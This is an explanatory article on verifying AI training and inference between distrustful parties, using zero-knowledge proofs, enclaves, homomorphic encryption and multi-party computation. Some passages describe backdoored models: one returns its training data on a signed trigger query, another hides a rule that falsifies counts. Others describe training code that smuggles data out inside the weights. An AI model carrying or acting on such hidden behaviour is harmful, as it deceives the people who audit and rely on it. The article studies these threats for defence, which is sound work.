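Commitments to datasets usually use a *Merkle tree*. To build one, A hashes each record together with a random number, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. C receives only the root. To show later that a dataset of eight photographs contains a particular one, A reveals that photograph, its random number and three other hashes, one from each level below the root. C recalculates the root from these and compares it with the one it holds. For a million photographs, 20 hashes are enough. A can also do this calculation inside a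 zero-knowledge proof, so that C never sees the photograph.

Proving that a photograph is not in the dataset is harder. A could build a second tree with the records sorted by their plain hashes, prove that it is sorted, and show C the two neighboring entries that the hash of C's photograph would fall between. But cropping a photograph by one pixel changes its hash completely, so this proof rules out only exact copies. A program that compares C's photograph with every image in the dataset could catch altered copies too. Running it inside an enclave would also keep A from learning which photograph C is worried about.

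Both tests cover only the dataset A committed to. C still needs evidence that A trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

### Proving the training

A proof of training has to cover more than a proof of inference, because it also includes the gradients and weight updates over thousands or millions of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* reports that another system, zkDL, proved a forward and backward pass for a network of the same size in tens of seconds, which would bring the total below two weeks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls the method feasible for "useful,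 albeit limited, models", which might include an aircraft counter.

Proving randomly chosen steps takes less time:

1. Before training, A commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the training program, including the random seed that decides the order of the records.
2. After each step, A saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, and commits to it.
3. Once A has fixed all the commitments, C picks some steps at random.
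4. For each of them, A proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, and that training on this batch turns the checkpoint before the step into the one after it.
5. C confirms that the last checkpoint is the model A uses to answer queries.

If A cheated in a fraction f of the steps, the probability that n random samples all miss the cheating is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1%, 459 samples give a 99% chance of catching it. At Kaizen's speed, proving 459 steps would take less than five days.

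Cheating in a single step is much harder to catch. A could train honestly for 9,999 steps and replace all the weights with those of a different model in the remaining one. The 459 samples would include that step less than 5% of the time. C could insist on a simpler proof for every step, for example that the weights moved no further than they would in ordinary training.

Once A has proved how it trained the model, it can answer other questions about the same data. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Later, an auditor can request the result of any function of the hidden data, such as the share of photographs labeled as snow-covered, with a proof that the result is right. Liang and colleagues report that ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per training step for a model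 with 3.5 million weights.

### A design for the largest training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to apply sampling to models with hundreds of billions of weights. The paper cites an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. It estimates that its own method would raise the developer's costs by 2–10%.

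The proposed proofs would cover the GPUs' floating-point calculations directly, without an integer copy. Since the order of additions affects the rounding, the developer has to fix that order to be able to repeat any step exactly. Fixing the order made training a seven-billion-weight Llama model 1.6–8.2% slower in tests on eight H100s. Rounding also rules out Freivalds' quick check of a matrix product, because the two sides of the check would round differently even for an honest answer.

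During training, the GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. An auditor's device on the network would hash the traffic between servers, which makes it harder for the developer to invent records of a computation that never took place. To check a step, the auditor picks random entries in the committed results. The developer then reruns the step from saved weights and proves that those entries are correct. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, 4,605 samples miss them all with probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

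A limit on computation would work as a running total. The developer commits to a maximum before training starts, and every step proof adds the operations in that step and shows that the total is still below the maximum. A developer who wanted to exceed the limit could try several things:

- **Train a larger model than declared.** The hash tree of the weights would then have the wrong shape, or its layers wouldn't match the declared ones.
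- **Take extra steps.** The network device would count more exchanges between servers than the developer reported.
- **Use extra data.** If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, a random check of one input would pass with probability 1/α. Seven checks catch a doubling of the data with 99% probability, but catching an extra 10% takes 49.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit for a $100 million training run would cost $15,000–25,000. A broader audit, with 10,610 challenges over 100,000 steps, would cost about $326,000. Even if every challenge fell on a different step, that audit would check parts of fewer than 11% of the steps, and most challenges would cover a single operation. It is therefore better suited to detecting widespread cheating than to finding one altered step.

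Nobody has built the full system. According to the proposal, a working version is about three years away and 13 problems remain unsolved. The riskiest is proving that the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates the gradient, was computed correctly in floating-point arithmetic. The proposal reports that nobody has done this even for a model with a million weights. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centers, so it wouldn't yet cover many of the most capable models.

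The network device can't record traffic inside a server. A might train its aircraft counter on one server, in which case the device would record nothing. A compute limit applies only to the run that the auditor is watching. If A began with weights it had already trained elsewhere, the earlier computation wouldn't count toward the limit, so the auditor should insist on starting weights generated from an agreed random seed.

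### zkLLMPoT

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this cost by not proving the training at all. Despite the "PoT" in its name, which stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT proves how well the finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor then reveals the test texts. The developer can no longer adjust the model to suit them.
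4. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves the score, using sum-check and lookup tables.

The proof leaves out the gradients, the weight updates and the training data, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41–59 seconds on an A100 for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. For 13 billion weights, it takes 131 seconds. Checking takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17–20 MiB. Committing to the weights takes another 138–206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer has to do it only once.

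Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up the times for separate operations, not by running complete proofs of real models. They timed the operations on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, so a complete system could be slower.

A good score is weak evidence about the training data. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could detect a difference of that size, but many collections of biomedical text could have caused it. The same method can prove the model's error on a single record, but using that error to infer whether the record was in the training data is membership inference, which has the same false alarms with or without a proof.

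The developer also sees the test texts, so the auditor can't safely use them again. If C tested A's model on a stolen report, A would learn which report C had noticed was missing.

### Training inside an enclave

An enclave can support similar claims with much less computation, if the party trusts the machine. The enclave runs the training or counting program and signs a report with hashes of the program, the data and the result. *Laminator* (2024) introduced such reports for machine learning, and *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended them to language models, using Intel TDX and an H100 GPU.

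Large datasets don't fit in the enclave's memory. They stay on the host's disk, where the host could swap a record after the enclave has hashed the dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by hashing each record when the training program reads it. The program reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently every time. They turn each record into a number and multiply the numbers together. If three records become 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 in any order. (The real numbers are enormous, and each also covers the record's position in the dataset, so that the host can't swap two records.)

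The paper reports less than 11% overhead for common operations, in addition to the enclave's own overhead. Hashing from disk can add much more. Calculating statistics for a large book collection took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. The paper gives this overhead as 42.5% because it divides by the longer time. When the collection fitted in the enclave's memory, the overhead was negligible.

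Such a report could settle the question about snow for B. A program that both agencies have approved counts the photographs with that label, trains the model on the same files, and signs the count together with the hash of the weights. For C, the report has the same weakness as any enclave report from A's own machine, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their threat model.

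Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, tried to infer the training data's composition from the model. The checking party trains many models on data with the stated composition and many on data without it. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their first-layer weights, and applies the classifier to the model being checked. This needs no enclave, but it makes too many errors to rely on alone, so Duddu and colleagues add secure multi-party computation for disputed cases or spot checks. The method also requires A's weights, which A refuses to hand over.

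### Was the training differentially private?

A developer has a reason to cheat on differential privacy, because the noise it adds makes the model less accurate. Testing the finished model can't rule out cheating. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* by constructing a model with a back door. It answers ordinary queries as a private model would, but returns the training data when a query contains a message with a valid digital signature. An auditor without the signing key can't forge the signature, so no feasible number of test queries would reveal the back door.

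The auditor therefore needs evidence about the training. Bell and colleagues found a way to make a proof that takes less computation than the training itself, for models whose error forms a single bowl when plotted against the weights. Finding the bottom of the bowl can take many passes over the data, but checking that a point is near the bottom takes one, because the gradient there is close to zero. The developer also proves that it added the right noise. On a task the size of a standard set of handwritten digits, the check took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The error of a neural network doesn't have such a simple shape, so the method doesn't apply to A's aircraft counter or to language models.

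*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines an enclave on the main processor with ordinary, unprotected GPUs. The GPUs do most of the computation, calculating and clipping the gradients. The enclave keeps the official copy of the weights, adds the noise, and recalculates a random selection of the GPUs' results to check them. Training on language-model tasks took 4.4–14.9% longer than ordinary differentially private training, while running everything in the enclave took 8 to 9 times as long. The GPUs can read the data, but that doesn't matter when the data owner runs them.

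Random checks can miss a developer who tampers with only a few steps. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, tampering with fewer than 50 steps, at most 1% of the run, barely improved the model and caused no measurable extra leakage. They tested three attacks and caution that others may work better.

### Keeping both the model and the test secret

An evaluator who sends test questions to a company's model risks revealing them to the company, which could then train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the company would have to hand over the model's weights.

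In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the model and the test in the same enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed score with hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the weights have the same hash, so the company can't pass the test with one model and sell another.

A prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. The researchers expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little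 as fivefold.

In August 2026, Google announced a test with one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, used unpublished safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own. The test ran on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

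Each side also had code it wanted to hide. Normally, both would read all the code before the enclave ran it. Trask and colleagues instead let each party redact parts of its code, provided the redacted parts called only functions from an approved list. The list contained basic mathematical operations from public software libraries, none of which could send data out of the enclave. The enclave ran the code only after both sides had approved it.

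The weak point of the evaluation was that it ran on Google's cloud, so the model's owner also controlled the machine that was supposed to hide the test from it. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, and that physically inspecting the memory wouldn't reveal the data. The TEE.fail attack contradicts this, because it needed no help from the manufacturers. Google is unlikely to attack its own servers to read safety prompts, but if A and C ran a test this way, neither should own the building where the server is kept.

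### What a commitment can't show

Suppose A commits to 50,000 photographs and proves every training step. C then knows which files A used in that run, but not whether the files are genuine, whether A had a right to them, or whether A left anything out of its declaration.

A could have mislabeled or fabricated some of the photographs. A proof that 20% of them show snow-covered airfields is based on the labels, so it remains valid even if they are wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a sample of the hidden data and proving that the classifier flags less than a certain share of the sample. This tests the contents of the data instead of the labels, but its reliability depends on how well the classifier recognizes those contents.

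A photograph has the same hash whether it was stolen or obtained legally. A could also leave stolen photographs out of the declared dataset, but train a first model on them and use it to label the declared photographs. A second model trained on those labelled photographs would benefit indirectly from the stolen ones, and every proof about its training would pass.

Evidence of where data came from must be produced outside the proof. A hospital could sign each scan when the scan is made, and a publisher could sign a license that includes a book's hash. A proof could then show that every record in the dataset carries such a signature. This works if the signer is independent of the data owner. A's photographs don't meet that condition, because they come from A's own satellites and only A could sign them.

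## Can a model answer a question that its owner never sees?

Proofs about A's model and its training do not hide B's photographs from A. A photograph may not be secret in itself, since B could have bought it from a commercial satellite company, but B wants to hide that it chose this one. If B sends forty photographs of one airfield in a week, A learns what B is worried about, and perhaps what it is planning.

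An enclave hides the query unless someone breaks the hardware's security. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation can hide it without a special chip, but need far more computation or network traffic.

### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, A calculates with numbers that it can't read. A toy version shows how this is possible. B picks a secret key, 10,007. To encrypt a digit, B adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

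3 → 3 + 10 × 4 + 10,007 × 52 = 520,407

2 → 2 + 10 × 6 + 10,007 × 31 = 310,279

To decrypt, B divides by the key and reads the last digit of the remainder. A has only the two long numbers, but it can add them to get 830,686. B divides the sum by 10,007, gets a remainder of 105 and reads the last digit, 5, which is 3 + 2. If A multiplies the two numbers instead, B gets a remainder of 2,666 and reads the last digit, 6, which is 3 × 2.

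The random multiples of 10 are called noise, and they grow with every multiplication. If A multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 again, the part that should be the remainder reaches 114,638, which is larger than the key. B then gets a remainder of 4,561 and reads its last digit, 1, but the correct digit is 8 because 3 × 2 × 3 is 18.

Numbers this small would be easy to crack. Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which works with approximate decimals and packs many of them into one ciphertext. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, packs 32,768. A query goes through these steps:

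1. B creates a secret key and a set of evaluation keys. The evaluation keys let A compute on B's ciphertexts but not decrypt them.
2. B encrypts the query and sends it to A.
3. A adds and multiplies the ciphertexts, using its own weights in readable form.
4. Each multiplication uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs low, A refreshes the ciphertext by carrying out the decryption calculation on encrypted data, with an encrypted copy of B's key. The result is the same number, still encrypted, with room for more multiplications. Cryptographers call this *bootstrapping*.
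5. A returns the encrypted answer, and B decrypts it.

With homomorphic encryption, whoever runs the program learns nothing about the inputs, the outputs or any value in between, unless somebody breaks the encryption (Kun, 2026, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*). A still sees when B sends queries, how many there are and how large they are.

A's weights stay on A's machine, but that alone doesn't keep them secret. The returned ciphertext can contain traces of the calculation that produced it, so A would have to add extra noise before sending it back. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the weights as public in Themis, their open-source system for running Llama 3 on encrypted prompts.

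### Why softmax is a problem

Softmax needs exponentials and a division, but CKKS can only add and multiply. The usual solution is to replace each function with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is close to eˣ near zero. At x = 1 it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148.

A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications and therefore more refreshes. Language models widen the range because a few of their internal values are much larger than the rest. Fan and colleagues adopt two earlier remedies. They put a fixed piece of public text before the prompt, which keeps the later values in a narrower range, and they transform the weights to spread large values over many positions. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026)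 instead uses a different encryption scheme to look up exact results in a table.

Softmax and similar steps don't always take the most time. In *MOAI*'s (2026) breakdown of one layer of Llama-3-8B, multiplying by the weight matrices outside attention takes about 18 seconds, three refreshes take 3.4 seconds and the activation function takes 0.8 seconds. Fan and colleagues found that an earlier design spent most of its matrix multiplication time converting the weights into a form that CKKS can use.

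### How fast encrypted models run

Speeds improved a lot during 2026, but only for small language models. *Cerium* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B took 241 seconds to read an encrypted 128-token prompt on one NVIDIA B200, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it took without encryption. The encrypted run needed 5,890 refreshes. On eight B200s, it took 43 seconds.

Fan and colleagues' system took 366 seconds to process a prompt of the same length on a single H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 on eight, and 21.6 on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPUs. Its software automatically divides the work. Eight H100s were only about four times as fast as one because many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

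On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a start-up from the Belgian university KU Leuven, released a public demonstration called Bel-0. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the demonstration runs Llama 3.1 8B at two tokens per second. According to *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (Le Fil IA, 2026), which summarizes a WIRED article, Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than an ordinary model and costs the company over 600 times as much to run. Cost is a better measure of the overhead than speed, because a company can increase speed by paying for more hardware.

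The demonstration is also very limited. Belfort's *Current limitations* limits the prompt to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 513. Bel-0 serves one user at a time and doesn't remember earlier questions. Le Fil IA reports that the demonstration used one key stored on Belfort's server, so the company could have decrypted the conversations. Homomorphic encryption doesn't require this setup, which removes the protection the method is supposed to provide. Belfort tells visitors not to enter real sensitive data.

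Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) judged such systems "far from practical deployment" in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*. Bel-0, released later, weakens that judgment for short questions to a small model, if the customer can pay hundreds of times the normal price.

A's aircraft counter could be much smaller than Llama. *Cerium* also reports running a small image classifier under encryption, which was 91.4% accurate, the same as without encryption. But its images were 32 by 32 pixels, too small to show the aircraft on an airfield. B would have to cut a satellite photograph into thousands of squares that size, or wait for encrypted models that can handle larger images.

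### Chips built for encrypted computing

Several teams are designing chips for homomorphic encryption. In June 2026 the Chinese team behind ChainMaker, a blockchain system, announced that it had solved the main technical problems in designing one. The chip calculates while it reads data from memory, which avoids much of the delay from moving large ciphertexts. *“长安链”攻克同态加密计算加速芯片关键技术* (田, 2026) reports that the chip is more than ten times as efficient as leading existing designs. Banks, for example, could use it to score small companies' credit on encrypted data.

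The article doesn't name the competing designs or give a result for a language model, so it isn't clear how much the chip would help B. The chip would have to overcome the slowdown from homomorphic encryption, which the article estimates at over 10,000 times. All the Llama results above came from ordinary GPUs, which, as You and colleagues point out, are fast and don't require manufacturing a special chip.

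### Splitting a secret between two servers

Secure multi-party computation divides a secret among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose one pixel in B's photograph has the value 7, and all calculations use remainders after division by 101. B picks a random number, 40, and sends it to one server, then sends 68 to the other, because 40 + 68 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. Each share looks random, so neither server learns anything about the pixel.

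If both servers know that the weight is 3, each multiplies its own share:

- 40 × 3 = 120, which leaves 19.
- 68 × 3 = 204, which leaves 2.

B adds 19 and 2 to get 21, which is 7 × 3. The servers didn't have to communicate.

A's weights are secret, however, so A has to split the 3 as well, say into 90 and 14. The product of the two secrets is now (40 + 68) × (90 + 14). This includes 40 × 14 and 68 × 90, and neither server has both numbers in either pair. The usual remedy is a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers and their product:

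1. Before the query arrives, a dealer picks 20 and 50. Their product, 1,000, leaves 91. The dealer splits all three numbers between the servers.
2. The servers use their shares to work out 7 − 20 and 3 − 50, which leave 88 and 54, and tell each other the results. These reveal nothing, because the servers don't know 20 or 50.
3. The servers now use the fact that 7 × 3 leaves the same remainder as 91 + 88 × 50 + 54 × 20 + 88 × 54. Each term contains at most one secret number, so each server can calculate its share alone.

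The right-hand side is 10,323, which leaves 21. The servers can use a triple only once, because reusing it would reveal the difference between two secrets. They therefore need fresh random numbers for every query.

Comparisons and activation functions need more elaborate preparation. In *function secret sharing*, the dealer first gives each server a key for a random mask. The servers then reveal the sum of a value and the mask, and each applies its key to that sum to get a share of the function's result. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses this method to evaluate many different functions with the same two operations.

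A and B could act as the two servers themselves. They wouldn't have to worry about the servers pooling their shares, because neither has a reason to give the other its data (A's weights and B's photographs). They would still need a dealer that each trusts not to help the other, or a slower method of producing the random numbers together.

### Time and traffic

*Hybrid* systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the other steps. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) compared 62 systems of all three kinds in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The table includes their figures for SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee, and the newer results for homomorphic encryption.

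| Method | System and model | Hardware and network | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | 8 H100s | 25.3 s to read 128 tokens | One upload, one download |
| Homomorphic encryption | Bel-0, Llama 3.1 8B | GPUs | About 0.5 s per token | One upload, one download |
| Two parties and a dealer | SIGMA, 7–13 billion weights | GPUs, 9.4 gigabits per second | 23–38 s per token | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
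| Three parties | PUMA, 7 billion weights | 20 gigabits per second | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token |
| Hybrid, two parties | BumbleBee, 7 billion weights | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token |

SIGMA's times exclude preparation, which includes delivering 255 GB of single-use keys. Over its network, that would take more than three and a half minutes, while the computation takes 23 seconds. FuseFSS improves on SIGMA, but delivering its keys would still take much longer than the computation. Ma and colleagues report that it is 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, with 9–16% less traffic and keys that are 20–24% smaller.

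Das and colleagues could directly compare the results of only one pair of systems out of 1,891. The other pairs differed in hardware, security or what their measurements included. Since 2024, the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project about two minutes per token for SIGMA and over two hours for BumbleBee. The three interactive systems would exchange 18–58 GB per token, which would take 24–77 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

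Homomorphic encryption therefore suits two agencies in different countries better, because it requires them to exchange data only at the start and the end. Das and colleagues' projections for homomorphic encryption are now too pessimistic, because they are based on an older system that took about 28 minutes per token for a single query.

### Participants who cheat

Most of these systems assume that every participant follows the protocol but may try to learn more than it should. Cryptographers call such a participant *semi-honest* or "honest but curious". A *malicious* participant may break the protocol in any way. In the example with two servers, the second could return 3 instead of 2, and B would calculate 22 instead of 21 without noticing.

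One defense is to attach a secret tag to each value. Suppose B picks the number 10, keeps it secret, and splits 10 × 7 = 70 between the servers too. The servers also multiply their shares of this tag by 3, and B gets 210, which leaves a remainder of 8. The correct answer times 10 also leaves 8, so B accepts the answer. A server that adds 1 to the answer must add 10 to the tag, but it would have to guess that number because B kept it secret. Real systems use much larger numbers, so a guess almost never succeeds.

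The servers must now carry the tags through the whole computation. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports that protection against cheating made queries take 2.5–3.5 times as long on a local network and 1.9–2.0 times as long over a long-distance one. BERT-Base, an old model with 110 million weights, took 3.83 seconds per query on the local network. Trusted hardware modules prepare the random numbers in this design, so B still depends on hardware.

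Homomorphic encryption alone does not protect B from a false answer. A can't see the photograph, but it could build a rule into the encrypted computation that lowers the count whenever the image resembles a particular base. A would never find out whether the rule had applied, and B would get a wrong count with no sign that it had been altered.

### Hiding the query and checking the answer

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes how a client can use two servers to query a model whose weights are public. Neither server learns anything about the query, and the client checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. Both protections hold even if the servers cheat, as long as they don't work together.

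The protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, which doesn't check the answer, and the servers do no more work than for ordinary inference. Public weights help because each server can multiply its share by the weights directly, as in the example with 7 and 3. A client needs only 179 megabytes of storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 gigabytes to run it locally. However, according to *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the check relies on a trusted party to set it up without colluding with the server that does the computation.

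Merbaum and colleagues use one server and no trusted setup. The client adds a random mask to its data, the server multiplies the masked data by the weights, and the client subtracts the mask's effect. Calculating that effect would normally take as much work as the original multiplication. They avoid this by building each mask from a few columns of a public table. Anyone can calculate the products of these columns with the weights in advance. The client then checks the server's results with a faster variant of Freivalds' check. The tables take up a lot of space on the client's machine.

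In Maverick's most impressive speed results, a laptop generated 7–15 tokens per second with Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights, but the server could read the prompt. In the private mode, the client and server have to exchange data for every matrix product, which is too slow over a long-distance connection. Merbaum and colleagues tested that mode inside a data center, where a trusted GPU passed masked work from Qwen2.5-72B to an untrusted one next to it. The trusted side took 19–27 milliseconds per token, excluding mask preparation. B would still need a machine it trusts in the data center.

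Maverick can't keep A's weights secret from B, even if A runs the server. B, as the client, sees the result of each matrix product in readable form, so it could solve for the weights after several thousand different inputs.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) starts from a system that already hides the query and uses that secrecy to catch a provider running the wrong model. The user inserts three extra tokens at random places in the prompt, with instructions that keep them from affecting the real text. A trusted party has already calculated the right output for those tokens. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so to pass it has to process them all with the correct model. The test can detect even a small change to the model. Rounding differences between runs changed the outputs by at most 10.9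 on the paper's scale, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471.

But a provider that skips one token of a 100-token prompt goes undetected 97% of the time, if the privacy method lets it work on tokens separately, as secret sharing does. Pal and colleagues' second version adds one of 100 secret signals to every token and checks whether a small program can recover the signal from the output. A provider that skips a token has a 1% chance of guessing its signal. The program recovers each signal about 99% of the time, but the user rejects the answer if even one token fails. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time. Accepting a few errors would fix this, but it would also let a provider skip a few tokens.

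The second version, running on SIGMA, took 22.1 seconds per token with Llama-2-7B, and Pal and colleagues describe it as about 15 times as fast as zkLLM. But zkLLM is no longer the fastest proof system. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one new token of Llama 4, a much larger model, after a prompt eight times as long. Pal and colleagues also report 22.2 seconds per token for their own method over a 305 megabit-per-second connection. This is hard to reconcile with Das and colleagues' report that SIGMA exchanges 12 GB per token, because sending that much at that speed would take over five minutes.

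### Sending the query into an enclave instead

An enclave protects the query, the weights and the correctness of the answer at once, and Allen and colleagues note that it can even hide the program. On well-adapted software this costs a few percent of the model's speed. The cryptographic methods each leave out something that A or B needs:

| Method | Who could still learn the query | Are A's weights secret from B? | How B checks the answer |
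|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, run by A | Nobody without B's key | Yes, if A adds enough noise to the answer | It can't |
| Gupta and colleagues | The two servers, if they work together | No, the weights are public | With information from the model's owner |
| Merbaum and colleagues, private mode | Nobody, unless the masks are breakable | No, the weights are public | With a random check of the matrix products |
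| Pal and colleagues, with SIGMA | The servers, if they work together | No, the weights are public | With hidden test tokens, which can give wrong results |
| Enclave | A host that breaks the hardware | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | With a signed report |

Whichever agency hosts the enclave, the other has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware. Pal and colleagues suggest adding their hidden tests to an enclave, so that no one could pass off a different model just by forging a report. The tests would help B check the answer, but they wouldn't keep the photograph secret from someone who had broken into the enclave.

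B could pay to use homomorphic encryption on the few photographs that A must never see, and use an enclave for the rest. A would then know which queries B considered the most sensitive and when B sent them. To hide this, B would have to use homomorphic encryption on some unimportant photographs too.

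## What changes when the other party is an ally, a competitor or a rival state?

How much B should spend on hiding its photographs depends on how far A would go to see them. An ally might read a log that it had promised not to keep, but it probably wouldn't attach probes to the server's memory, whereas a rival state would. The table compares three versions of the example. In the version with competitors, A is an analysis firm that sells aircraft counts, and B is another analysis firm that wants to run A's model on its own photographs.

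| | Allies | Competitors | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Agencies A and B | Companies A and B | States A and C |
| Host | A, B, or both in a building they share | A cloud company | A |
| Chip maker | Usually an American company that both accept | The same | None that both accept |
| What a party might do | Keep logs, copy data, cut off the other's access | Exploit software flaws, copy the model through its answers | Open the machine, forge reports, plant a flaw in a chip |
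| What holds it back | The alliance | Courts and customers | The risk of getting caught |
| Most suitable method | Enclave, plus homomorphic encryption for a few queries | Enclave in a commercial cloud, plus query limits | Zero-knowledge proof for a single answer, re-running of samples to monitor a whole data center |

### Allies

Ukraine already lets an ally train AI on its data without handing the data over. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported in March that Ukraine's defence minister had announced a platform for training drone software without giving away sensitive data. In August Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and in September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*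 (Livingstone, 2026) describes a collection of more than five million labeled battlefield images, which the companies use inside a closed system and can't download. Ukraine also anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay, to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting.

In this arrangement, developers submit their training code to Ukraine's platform, which runs it on the data, and outside firms audit the platform's security every year, according to a Ukrainian official quoted in United24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI*. This is ordinary access control, and because Ukraine controls the platform, it doesn't need an enclave to hide the images from a host. The British companies are more exposed, because Ukraine could presumably read their code.

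Some of what the companies learn from the data does leave Ukraine. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, one pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fiber-optic cables into sensors, and was about to go into service at a British defence site. A trained model can retain traces of its training data, and training code written to steal data could leak much more by hiding images in the weights. Four bits in each of ten million weights would hold 5 megabytes, enough for dozens of compressed photographs. Rounding the weights before release would erase data hidden in their last digits, but not what the model had memorized during ordinary training.

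Ukraine also depends on an ally's supplier. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a second training platform, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. That software is part of the trusted computing base, so Ukraine has to trust it with images of the drones its forces are trying to shoot down.

In *On collaborative artificial intelligence and cybersecurity operations between allies*, Bogdanov argues that each ally should control its own part of the infrastructure. Bogdanov is chief scientific officer of Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops secure multi-party computation. The essay predates the EU's adoption of its AI Act. At the time, the most popular cloud companies were American, and none offered a scalable way to compute securely across several clouds. The essay recommends multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, enclaves and *federated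 learning*, in which each party trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights.

The US Office of Naval Research Global has funded a Cybernetica project to build AI for allies using cryptographic protocols. Bogdanov proposes starting with low-risk pilots, such as joint health statistics for Europe and the United States, but gives no performance results. If A, B and a third ally each ran one server, no single ally could read B's photographs or A's weights. At the speeds measured so far, the allies could probably run only small models, which might include one that counts aircraft.

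For most queries, an enclave in a building that both agencies guard is more practical, with homomorphic encryption reserved for the most sensitive photographs.

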